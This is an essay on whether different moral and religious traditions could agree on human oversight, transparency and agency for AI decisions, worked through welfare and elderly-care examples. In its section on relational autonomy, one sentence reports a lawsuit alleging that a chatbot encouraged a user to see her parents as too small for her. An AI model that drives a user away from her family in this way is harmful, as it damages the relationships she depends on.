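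### Maritain's condition

In 1947 UNESCO sent scholars and writers a questionnaire on the basis of human rights. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches", according to UNESCO. This overstated their range, since most of the replies came from Europe and North America. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain introduced the published collection with a story that he repeated in *Man and the State* (1951), about a UNESCO meeting where somebody was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. In the Catholic Herald's version, those people explained that "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why".

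Maritain was not directly involved in making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as the historian Samuel Moyn notes in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*, though people often attribute the remark to its drafters. The story still fits the outcome. When the General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948, forty-eight states voted for it and none against, while the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained.

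Maritain thought that his own justification, based on natural law, was the only true one, but that he could still work with people who were equally sure of theirs. He also correctly expected trouble later, because people who agree on a list of rights can rank them differently. States took until 1966 to turn the Declaration into binding treaties, and they wrote two covenants instead of one, partly because Western and communist governments disagreed about the relative importance of civil and economic rights.

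### A truce and five alternatives

Suppose a country's two main parties pass a law that lets anyone ask an official to review their case if software refuses them a benefit. The Liberals believe the state owes every citizen a hearing. The Nationalists see no value in hearings, but they expect to lose the next election and fear the Liberals will use the software against Nationalist voters.

John Rawls would call the Nationalists' support a *modus vivendi*, or truce. His example in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was the Catholics and Protestants of sixteenth-century Europe, who tolerated each other only while neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the principle for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook, so it would keep supporting the principle even after a landslide victory. Rawls thought a truce could become an overlapping consensus if people lived under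 it long enough to value it. However, he developed the idea for a single democracy, and the list of human rights he later proposed for all peoples was much shorter than the Universal Declaration's.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied a similar idea across cultures in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He separated a norm of conduct from the philosophy that justifies it and from the legal form that enforces it. Two societies could agree that the state must not ruin anyone through an uncorrected mistake, even if one lets the victim sue and the other punishes the official. The consensus is "unforced" because neither society has to adopt the other's philosophy. Taylor expected agreement to come first, but thought people would eventually need to understand each other's reasons to maintain it.

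The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked at particular decisions instead. In 1995 he introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a rule or a ruling without settling the theory behind it. They may all want to protect an endangered species, some for the sake of nature and others because it might yield a medicine. When a court leaves the theory out of a ruling, the losing side also isn't told that its whole philosophy is wrong. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle such as free speech but disagree about what it covers. The UN's resolution on human oversight is closer to this second kind of agreement.

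Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. Yet he and the marchers might have disagreed about how to pay for health care. Walzer calls a society's full set of values and practices a thick morality. Thin morality is what these moralities share, and people notice it mostly in a crisis. He did not think anyone could build a detailed morality for everyone from thin morality.

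Martha Nussbaum asks what people are actually able to do and be. *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities, including being adequately nourished, planning one's own life and having some control over one's surroundings. She argues that a government must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. By this standard, giving Bismillah Bee her rice would not excuse the state from listening to her. Nussbaum hoped that people of different religions could endorse the list as an overlapping consensus.

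These accounts lead to different expectations about how long an agreement will last.

| Account | If one party becomes much stronger | If the technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Truce | It abandons the principle once it no longer needs protection. | Each party recalculates what the principle costs it. |
| Rawls | It keeps the principle, because its moral reasons have not changed. | The principle lasts while every outlook still supports it. |
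| Taylor | It keeps the norm, provided nobody forced the norm on it. | Societies keep the norm and revise their legal forms. |
| Sunstein | Habit and precedent give the practice some protection. | Old rulings stand, but new cases reopen the argument. |
| Walzer | Outsiders recognise blatant abuse and protest, but expect little more. | The thin principle gives little guidance, so societies diverge. |
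| Nussbaum | People's entitlement stays the same, whether or not the strong respect it. | The threshold stays and the means of reaching it change. |

Rawls's prediction is partly true by definition. If the Nationalists win and repeal the law, he can say that they had only ever agreed to a truce. A signature doesn't show whether a party is committed to a principle or only to a truce, so the best evidence is whether the party has kept to the principle when it could have dropped it and gained by doing so.

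### Three applications to AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind applied Rawls's idea to AI. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI rather than the true moral theory. Even someone who had discovered the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on them.

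Human rights are Gabriel's first candidate for a global overlapping consensus. Some people support them because life is sacred, others because citizens and states have a contract, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. But he points out that the rights most people accept, those against violence, settle few questions about AI, while rights to goods and services would settle more but have less support. He also asks whether words such as "fairness" are placeholders that hide disagreement. A real consensus would have to include all cultures, give concrete guidance, and last once people had seen it in practice. By that standard, he concluded, talk of a consensus on AI might be premature. Six years later there is more concrete guidance, at least in the EU, but people have hardly any experience of living under it.

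ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. Drawing on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, they argue that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose. For example, many Western commentators described China's social credit system as a single score for 1.4 billion citizens, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. The researchers also argue that governments can agree on practical rules even where real differences remain. Their example is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, an awkward choice because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

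ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also answer two objections to this approach. Pak-Hang Wong objected that norms with many justifications risk becoming too thin to have any moral content, and Johnny Søraker considered the worry that such agreements are fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier when several philosophies support it. This is only partly right, because one party's reason does not keep another party in the agreement. Suppose ten states each support human oversight for a separate reason, and each has an independent 95% chance of still accepting its reason in ten years. The chance that all ten stay is about 60% (0.95^10), but the chance that at least seven stay is 99.9%. If all ten relied on one shared reason with the same odds, there would be a 95% chance that everyone stayed and a 5% chance that everyone left. Having many reasons therefore protects a principle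 from total collapse but makes unanimity harder to keep, which is a problem for a baseline meant to bind every government.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to a dispute among AI policy experts. One camp worried about present harms such as biased software, and the other about the long-term dangers of much more advanced systems. Both could still support the same policy, such as limits on military AI. Stix and Maas think such an agreement suits the two camps when their dispute looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

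Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may break without notice, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is a vague agreement that AI should be "responsible", which stops people arguing about principles without producing any policy. They therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

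One of their historical models is the community of scientists who prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty held for thirty years, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had disappeared and American worries had turned to other countries. Practical agreement of this kind, like a truce, can end when the circumstances behind it change. The two camps in AI policy also had far more in common than two cultures do, since many of their members read the same journals and wanted to influence the same governments.

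### The case for human oversight, premise by premise

An overlapping consensus on human oversight would need an argument like this:

1. Every major moral tradition gives people a reason to object when an official decision does someone serious harm by mistake and nobody can correct it.
2. AI systems contribute to such mistakes.
3. A person with enough authority, time and information can correct some of the mistakes that the system misses.
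4. Each tradition therefore gives its followers a reason to require such a person.
5. These different reasons support roughly the same requirement.
6. Governments will keep to the requirement when they become stronger or when it becomes expensive.

The opening premise is plausible. A believer in individual rights would say the state wronged Bee, a believer in benevolent government would say it failed to feed her, and a believer in divine judgement would say the official will have to answer for it. Few followers of these traditions would defend a mistake that starves a family, even though the same traditions give them reasons to respect authority and let decisions stand. The Telangana case is enough to support the second premise.

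The third premise depends on working conditions. It is strongest when the affected person brings new evidence, but it may weaken as AI improves. For example, a second AI system might have read Bee's papers and traced the car's owner faster than any official.

That possibility exposes a gap in the fourth premise. People who care only about accuracy have a reason to want mistakes corrected but no particular reason to want a human to correct them, while those who think a person in trouble deserves a hearing from another person want a human even if the machine is more accurate. Gabriel combines both reasons when he asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. He tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, both for safety and because they value their own freedom. Both reasons currently favour a human reviewer,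 but better machines would weaken the safety argument.

On the fifth premise, someone who believes in individual rights wants review for every person who asks, while someone concerned mainly with the community may be satisfied if inspectors check a sample and fix the database. Both can accept review on request for serious harms, because complaints also help officials find faults in the database. They would probably disagree about compulsory review of every decision, which costs the community much more.

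The last premise is a prediction about what governments will do, and governments may not follow moral traditions. Most of the binding duties are too new to have been tested, but data protection law offers some evidence. In 2025 Britain, which had left the EU, passed a law to make automation easier. It lifted much of the general restriction on fully automated decisions but kept the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. One rich democracy is weak evidence for a claim about all governments, but it points to the same narrow requirement as the fifth premise, which is human review on request.

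### Two courts and one word

A sceptic can accept all six premises and still expect the agreement to fail when it is applied. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The drivers challenged the closures under the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted this review as human intervention, but in 2023 the city's court of appeal found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

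The two courts sit in the same city and applied the same sentence of a regulation, so culture does not explain their disagreement. People who share a moral tradition also argue about what their principles require. The shared wording still narrowed the argument, because Uber had to show what its reviewers had done and could not simply say that software is reliable and drivers need no review.

But the Dutch case ended because a higher court had the last word, and governments have no such court for AI. If a ministry counted forty seconds and a click as review, other states could complain for decades. The objection therefore succeeds against a bare principle, but it is much weaker if the principle comes with a few fixed conditions and an outside body decides whether a government has met them. Such conditions could require the reviewer to look at the person's own evidence and be able to change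 the result.

### Whether people need to converge at all

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and two Canadian institutions, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt* that the search for shared values is a mistake. They reject the assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. If we drop the assumption, we can stop asking which values AI should have and ask how people who will always disagree can live together.

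Leibo and colleagues think institutions such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. People don't need to share values to obey a court. They may obey because they think its procedure is fair, because the police will enforce the ruling, because the system benefits them, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate thin (universal) morality from thick (local) morality. We learn both as children and society punishes us for breaking either, so a local custom can feel as universal as the ban on murder.

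Much of this leaves the case for oversight intact. Maritain, Rawls, Taylor and Sunstein all expected moral disagreement to last, and the six premises do not depend on a single ethics. A right to contest a decision is also the sort of institution Leibo and colleagues admire, since it lets people who disagree settle a dispute without violence. Their doubt about thin morality is more damaging, because it implies that even if European philosophers find it obvious that everyone wants a hearing, their confidence is poor evidence that people elsewhere do, and someone has to ask them. Their account of stability also raises a concern, since a baseline that governments obey only out of self-interest or fear lasts only as long as those motives do.

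Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, criticises both universal ethics and the idea that cultures have separate moralities. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* argues that values often do not exist until people create them through exchange between cultures. Fairness in AI, for example, might come to combine Western ideas of equity, Confucian harmony and divine justice in Islam. In a small example from the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, India's delegate Hansa Mehta objected to the words "all men", and the final text says "all human beings".

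The evidence that AI principles are being co-created is weak. Younas read through the keywords of a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks and found ten shared themes, which include transparency and human dignity but not human oversight. These themes are one person's interpretation, and many of the frameworks repeat one another, which can produce matching lists without any co-creation. To show co-creation, a researcher would need drafts from before and after a negotiation that reveal a change neither side had proposed at the start.

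If people come to value a principle by helping to write it, governments that had no part in writing a baseline have less reason to defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Identical rules, a treaty minimum or equivalent protection

Governments that share a principle still have to choose a legal form for it. They could adopt identical rules, which are easy to compare but suit some countries badly. For example, a requirement that companies train their reviewers does little where most people work outside registered companies. Governments could also agree on a treaty minimum and let each state add to it, as the Council of Europe's Convention does. Or they could accept different rules and judge them by the protection they achieve, an approach called functional equivalence.

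*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, makes the most ambitious case for equivalence. It examines 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model first coded the documents by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They treated a theme as a priority for a forum if its documents mentioned the theme at least eight times.

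All four forums shared ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. Human oversight, transparency and human agency are not among the ten. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums agree on which problems to solve but use different tools. To address biased AI, for example, APEC favours supervised trials, ASEAN wants safeguards in systems before companies deploy them, the African Union aims to close underlying social gaps, and the G20 calls for more varied training data.

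The study shows that these forums have their own priorities and are not just choosing between American, Chinese and European models. It does not show that their tools work equally well, because it examined what the forums wrote and did not measure results. The section on transparency has the same problem. ASEAN's guide calls for telling people when an AI system is involved in a decision, while the African Union's counterpart is a sentence saying that AI must fit the culture and aspirations of African people. Following ASEAN's guide would have meant telling Bee that Samagra Vedika existed, which the African Union's sentence, however reasonable, does not require.

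The researchers apply the idea even more loosely to data policy. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, while the African Union and ASEAN want more national control. The researchers call these approaches functionally equivalent because each solves a problem for its own members. By that definition, almost any two policies are equivalent. If one ministry allows no appeals to save money and another allows them to correct errors, their policies would be equivalent because each solves its ministry's problem. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), a summary of the study, says that the forums represent 62% of the world's economy. The study itself gives that figure for APEC alone, whose members include the United States and China.

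Turobov and colleagues make a better point about people whom rules for companies never reach. ASEAN estimated in 2020 that very small businesses employed about 117 million people in the region, far more than formal firms did. A street vendor may depend on a credit score in her payment app, and she has no employer or legal department to deal with it. They suggest regulating the tool instead. They also argue that in countries that lack the staff to comply, training officials enforces rules better than penalties do. Human oversight needs trained staff, but course attendance records are not evidence that those staff catch mistakes.

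### How to check that two systems are equivalent

Two welfare offices can both have human oversight on paper while one corrects more than twice as many mistakes as the other. Suppose each office wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. In the first, officials check every refusal before it takes effect and correct 600 of the mistakes. The second has no such check but allows appeals. Only 30% of the wrongly refused people appeal, and officials correct 90% of those cases, or 270 mistakes.

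The second office could catch up with the first without copying it. If it sent everyone a clear reason and took appeals by phone, and 70% of the wrongly refused people appealed, it would correct 630 mistakes. But the total would not show that families who appeal go without food while they wait, or that the people who never appeal are probably the poorest and those who cannot read the letter. A fair comparison would have to include the delay and who gets left out.

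Policy documents don't contain any of these numbers, so somebody has to collect them. Inspectors could plant known mistakes in the officials' files and visit a random sample of refused households. If about 8% of refusals were wrong, 400 visits would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly three percentage points, and even a poor state could afford that many.

The EU has long experience of judging whether foreign laws are equivalent to its own. In 2015 its Court of Justice held that, to pass the EU's "adequacy" test, another country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but may use different means. Turobov and colleagues wrongly describe the test as asking whether the other country's law is identical. In the same ruling, the Court annulled the European Commission's finding that American arrangements were good enough. It annulled the replacement in 2020, largely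 because of American surveillance and the lack of effective remedies for Europeans. The Commission was a poor judge of equivalence because it had a trade relationship to protect. Correcting it took an independent court and the persistence of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner whose complaints began both cases.

Trade law deals with the same problem by making the country that claims equivalence prove it. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, an importing country must accept another country's different measures if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they give the same level of protection. The exporter must also allow inspections and tests on request. An AI baseline could borrow both rules, but a welfare ministry would lack the incentive that leads a meat-exporting country to open its slaughterhouses to foreign inspectors. Foreign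 lenders and donors could create an incentive by making inspection a condition of funding the ministry's software.

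## How Confucian, African, Buddhist and Islamic thought treat the three principles

The case for an overlapping consensus began with the premise that every major moral tradition gives people a reason to object when nobody can correct a harmful official mistake. That premise was easy to accept in the case of the family that lost its rice. A decision inside a family is a harder test, because the traditions contain much more teaching about families, and some of their thinkers doubt that an adult should simply decide for herself.

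Suppose Irene, who is 82 and lives alone, has fallen three times since the spring. She forgets some of her pills but can explain clearly that she wants to stay at home. Her insurer uses an AI system that analyses her medical records, data from a motion sensor in her hall and a questionnaire from her children. It recommends a care home, where it estimates her risk of a serious fall in the next year at 12%, compared with 30% at home. Its second option is for Irene to stay at home while her daughter Clara gives up her job. The insurer pays in full only for the first option, and Irene's son Paul, who lives abroad, wants to accept it. But the questionnaire asked only about relatives, so the system has no data about the neighbour who sleeps in Irene's spare room most nights. Counting the neighbour would lower the estimated risk at home to 18%.

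### Confucian thought: roles, manners and remonstrance

Confucians think people are born into a web of relationships and become fully persons by learning to fill their roles in it. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Pak-Hang Wong argues that philosophers of technology have neglected *li*, usually translated as "ritual". *Li* includes funerals, court ceremonies and everyday manners, and it concerns how people do things as well as what they do. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call it filial piety to keep their parents fed, when they also feed their dogs and horses. So even if the system is right about the care home, Paul would fail his mother by forwarding her the report with a link to the brochure.

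Wong would judge a care technology partly by whether the people it serves recognise it as care. He accepts that the caring gestures of a robot that feels nothing can be good enough if they fit the community's manners and the old person sees them as care. Other Confucian writers reply that a machine only performs emotions and has no real relationship with anyone, so it can help adult children care for their parents but cannot fulfil their duty for them. Sun and Li (2025) compare levels of robotic care with the traditional duties of supporting, pleasing and respecting one's parents, and worry that robots make it unclear who is responsible and reduce old people to objects.

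Confucians also have a reason for human oversight that would hold even if the system made no errors. *Family caring for the elderly during the pandemic in Hong Kong* (2022) describes caring for one's parents as essential to becoming a virtuous person. If Clara and Paul let the software decide, Irene might be safe, but they would miss part of their own moral education. This is a reason for the children to decide, but it has little bearing on whether an official at the insurer should check the decision.

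Confucian filial piety sometimes allows children to disobey their parents, and it requires them to remonstrate with parents who do wrong. In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, Alexis Elder (2023) discusses Nina, a fictional stroke patient whose robot refuses to help until she asks politely. Nina also shouts at her daughter, who has come to dread visiting. When researchers put the case to focus groups, many people, especially older ones, thought a mere robot had no business controlling her. Elder focuses instead on Nina's relationship with her daughter, and recalls Shun, a legendary king who married without asking his abusive parents because obeying them would have made him bitter towards them. Elder thinks a robot should not reinforce an old person's wishes when that damages her relationships or her ability to act morally. A designer who follows this advice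 gives the user less control than the principle of agency seems to require.

Rulers also have duties in Confucian thought. The philosopher Mencius held that a good ruler secures people's livelihoods before punishing them for crimes, and imperial China had officials whose job included criticising the emperor. This tradition supports oversight of the state. But Wong (2021), in *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong*, describes a Chinese government and technology companies that take an active role in people's lives. *Datong*, or "great unity", is a classical ideal of a society that looks after everyone, including old people without families. A government inspired by it might readily give Irene an AI adviser but be slower to accept that she can refuse its advice.

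Confucians disagree most about who decides. The bioethicist Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medical ethics rests on the family's decision rather than the patient's. Families in the region have often kept a grave diagnosis from the patient. The political philosopher Joseph Chan defends a more liberal Confucianism, in which people fall back on rights when relationships break down. Wong admits a related difficulty in his own approach. He says Confucians will tend to reject new technology just because it is new unless they can explain why *li* should bind people and how it may change.

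### African thought: persons through other persons

*Ubuntu*, a Zulu word for being human, is often summed up as "I am because we are". *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* notes that scholars have discussed the idea for more than a century and that some think it impossible to define. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Sabelo Mhlambi (2020) uses ubuntu to argue that Western thinkers defined personhood by rationality, and that automated decisions do harm by violating the relationships that make someone a person. An engineer would see a missing field in the questionnaire that left out Irene's neighbour, but Mhlambi could say that the system was wrong about who Irene is.

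The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, has developed a more systematic theory. He holds that people have dignity because they can share a way of life and care for one another. In a 2021 essay he argued that AI should not maximise total welfare, partly because people owe more to their families than to strangers. A system that minimised falls among all the insurer's customers might advise Clara to spend her evenings with a stranger who falls more often than Irene. Metz would reject that advice even if it would prevent more falls. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly argues that a clinical AI's recommendation can be medically sound and still ignore a patient's family obligations, religious commitments or ability to follow it.

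African philosophers disagree about how much authority the community has. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people become persons gradually, by taking part in a community whose claims come first. He thought personhood grows with age, so Irene would have more of it than her children. Kwame Gyekye of Ghana replied that people are also individuals with rights, who can step back from their community and reject its values. Followers of Menkiti could ask Irene to give way if the whole family and the neighbours agreed on the care home, whereas Gyekye would give her much more protection.

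Another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwasi Wiredu, described traditional councils that talked until they reached a consensus. Transparency by that standard would mean giving the reasons for a decision to everyone who has to live with it, rather than to one person, so more people would learn about Irene's health. According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), writers on AI often invoke Ubuntu merely to affirm values that everybody shares, but some use it to challenge the idea that privacy is one person's control over her data and that a single act of consent settles the matter.

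Ubuntu is also only one part of African thought. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024) objects to treating Africa as a place with little theory, where only relational ideas are worth mentioning. An AI guideline that represents African thought only with a paragraph on Ubuntu deserves the same criticism.

### Relational autonomy

Relational autonomy is the view that people become and remain self-governing through their relationships with others. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) distinguishes it from autonomy as agency, which is the ability to act on one's own beliefs and reasons, and autonomy as authenticity, which is a fit between one's choices and one's true values. Agency and authenticity can both describe a person considered alone, but a relational account must also describe the people and institutions around her.

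Feminist philosophers developed the idea in several versions. In the causal version, relationships build and sustain the ability to choose. Irene, for example, works out what she wants by talking to Clara and would think less clearly without those talks. In the constitutive version, certain relationships are part of autonomy itself. A woman whose husband controls all her money may think well and be content, but on this version she isn't fully autonomous, because he could overrule her at any time. Critics fear that this version lets outsiders declare contented people unfree.

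Catriona Mackenzie (2014) distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination requires freedoms and real opportunities, self-governance requires the skills to make and carry out choices, and self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to speak for one's own life. Irene may have the skills and still lack an affordable alternative to the care home. If she has heard for months from her children and a computer that she is confused, she may also stop thinking that her view counts.

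In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) combine these theories with Ubuntu. They argue that AI guidelines treat autonomy as rational self-determination, a mainly liberal Western idea, and so miss many ways it can be violated, especially through harms that continue the effects of colonisation. For example, a company could get consent from every speaker of a small language before training a system on their recordings, yet give the community as a whole no say in what the company does with its language.

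The relational view adds a harm to look for under the third principle, the loss of relationships with other people. *Fatal deception* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT told a 32-year-old woman that her parents "played roles in a story too small for your soul". A regulator who checked only whether she was free to close the app would miss this harm.

It also raises the question of who besides the user may contest a decision. Under the GDPR, the right to human intervention belongs to the person the decision is about, who can ask a non-profit to complain on their behalf. The AI Act lets anyone report a suspected breach to the regulator. But neither law clearly entitles Clara to a review of a plan under which she would lose her job. On a relational account, she should be able to contest that part of the plan in her own name. She should also be able to act for her mother if Irene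 asks her to, or if Irene can no longer express a view. The neighbour could give evidence without seeing the medical file.

The danger is that relatives have interests of their own. Paul may inherit the house, or may just want to stop worrying. Relational autonomy is still a theory of self-government, so it doesn't entitle him to govern his mother. Relatives should therefore be able to ask for a review, but not to block one that Irene wants or accept a decision on her behalf while she can speak for herself.

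Cultures do not divide neatly into relational and individualist ones. Elder warns against that contrast, and much of relational theory comes from Western universities. *Against Relationality* (2023) criticises the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane for presenting relational ethics as an alternative to Western rationalism while relying heavily on Western sources. This criticism weakens a claim about where her theory comes from, but it does not settle whether Clara should be able to ask for a review.

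### Buddhist thought: no fixed self

Most Buddhist schools deny that people have a fixed, independent self. In an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that "chariot" is a useful name for wheels, an axle and a frame put together, and that there is no separate chariot beyond these parts. He thinks the same is true of people. This might seem to imply that Irene has no self whose agency anyone could protect.

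The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has answered this worry as it applies to privacy. He argues that persons are, for practical purposes, as real as chariots, and that privacy rules make sense because those who invade privacy usually act from greed, hatred or delusion. The same answer works for agency. Whatever Irene ultimately is, moving her against her will causes suffering, and the insurer may be recommending the move out of greed.

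In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), Hongladarom argues that a good AI system must be ethically as well as technically excellent, which means it must help reduce suffering, and not only its users' suffering. The figures of 30% and 12% measure only one kind of suffering, so Irene's family would also have to consider her loneliness in the care home, Clara's lost career and the night staff who look after too many residents.

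Buddhists have a good reason to keep people responsible, because the Buddha identified karma with intention, and most people doubt that today's software has intentions. But Hongladarom's ideal is "machine enlightenment", a system free of selfish motives. Anyone who thought a machine had reached it would have less reason to put an ordinary, self-interested person in charge of it. The American philosopher Peter Hershock is more worried about systems that work as intended. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he argues that they capture people's attention and keep giving them what they want, which strengthens the habit of wanting. Buddhists would therefore revise the idea that agency means satisfying preferences. They could encourage Irene to be less attached to her house, and Paul to ask whether he is acting from fear.

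The Buddhist precept against lying supports transparency, but Buddhist texts also leave room for tact and perhaps for deception. In the *Lotus Sutra*, a father gets his children out of a burning house by promising them toy carts that aren't waiting outside, and the text clears him of lying because he meant to save them. Some Buddhists could use the parable to justify an adviser that tells Irene she is going to the care home for a fortnight. A stricter Buddhist would object that the father acted out of compassion, while an insurer that deceives Irene does so to save money.

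Buddhists also disagree about rights. Damien Keown argued in 1995 that the duties in Buddhist ethics imply rights for the people who benefit from them. Craig Ihara replied that a duty need not give anyone a right, and that introducing rights would change Buddhist ethics considerably. On Ihara's view, the insurer could have a duty to listen to Irene without her having a right to demand a hearing.

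### Islamic thought: a trust and an account

In the Qur'an (33:72), God offers a trust, the *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it, and humankind accepts. Many Muslim thinkers conclude that people hold their power, property and even their bodies as trustees, and must account to God for how they use them. Another verse (17:36) tells people not to follow what they have no knowledge of, because they will answer for their hearing, sight and hearts. A Muslim official could therefore hardly escape responsibility before God for a decision because an AI system had recommended it. Younas warns against treating divine accountability as too distinctive to compare with other ideas. In practice, it leads to the familiar requirement that a named person check the system's recommendation. Medieval Muslim rulers also held *mazalim* courts, where subjects could bring complaints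 against officials.

Islamic commercial law supports disclosure because it requires sellers to reveal defects and forbids contracts with excessive uncertainty. The Qur'an also forbids spying, so a Muslim family might ask whether the sensor should be in Irene's hall at all before asking how the software used the data.

The central concept for policy is *maslaha*, the public interest or the good. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, tied it to the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Two centuries later al-Tufi argued that in social matters the public interest could override the usual meaning of a text, a view most jurists rejected. In 2023 Ezieddin Elmahjub applied the dispute to AI ethics, arguing that Islamic law can support either a welfare-based or a duty-based reading of *maslaha*. On the welfare reading, a lower risk of falling is a strong argument for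 the care home. On the duty reading, the children start from the Qur'anic verse that forbids even a word of impatience towards an ageing parent (17:23), and many would regard the care home as a last resort.

Islamic thinkers see people as trustees, so they rarely treat a person's choice as the final source of value. They disagree about how far others may override that choice. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of a major school of law, held that a judge may not take away a sane adult's control of his property merely because he wastes it. Later jurists of his school explained that doing so would destroy the person's standing as a human being, which is worse than losing money. Abu Hanifa's two leading students disagreed and allowed the judge to intervene. His reasoning would help Irene against a son who thinks a bad decision proves she cannot decide, although she is risking her hip rather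 than her savings.

### What religious leaders have signed

Few believers read philosophers, so religious leaders have a better claim to speak for their communities. Many of these leaders have endorsed the same text, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). On 10 July 2024, sixteen more signatories added their names in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism and Sikhism among the faiths whose leaders signed.

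The signatories committed themselves to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, people must know when they are dealing with a machine, and somebody must always take responsibility for what a machine does. On decisions like the one about Irene, the Call is more tentative, describing "some form of 'duty of explanation'" as essential to consider. Human agency appears only in the introduction, as a wish to expand areas of freedom that "algorithmic conditioning" could threaten. The Call has no means of enforcement and does not require anyone to be able to stop a system or correct its decision, so a care insurer could sign it without changing its questionnaire.

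The Vatican reasoned that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet" because 85% of the world's people identify with a religion and leaders of all major religions have signed it. This claims far too much, since many of these religions have no leader who can commit their followers, and nobody asked the followers. The Asian leaders signed a text that a Catholic academy and two American companies had helped launch four years earlier. The text quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not derive its principles from Buddhist or Confucian ideas.

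The signing better supports a more modest claim, that these leaders found nothing in the principles that their faith obliged them to refuse. Andrea Ciucci, a Catholic priest who helped to organise the event, described an approach similar to Jacques Maritain's. He said that if the religions discussed theology "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could sit together to do something for humanity (RNS's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024)).

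Pope Leo XIV has since given the subject more weight within his own church. On 15 May 2026 he signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). It has no other signatories, so it adds no evidence of agreement between religions. It binds no government but could still influence policy. Leo dated it to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers, which inspired Catholic trade unions and political parties. Leo XIV was more specific than the Rome Call in October 2026, when, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

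### Who decides for Irene

Families guided by these four traditions could make several of the same demands on the insurer. They would want a person to take responsibility for the recommendation and someone to listen to Irene. They would also want to know what the system had assumed, or nobody would discover that it had missed the neighbour. A reviewer who visited Irene and asked who else was in the house could satisfy most of these families, and the new figure of 18% might end the argument.

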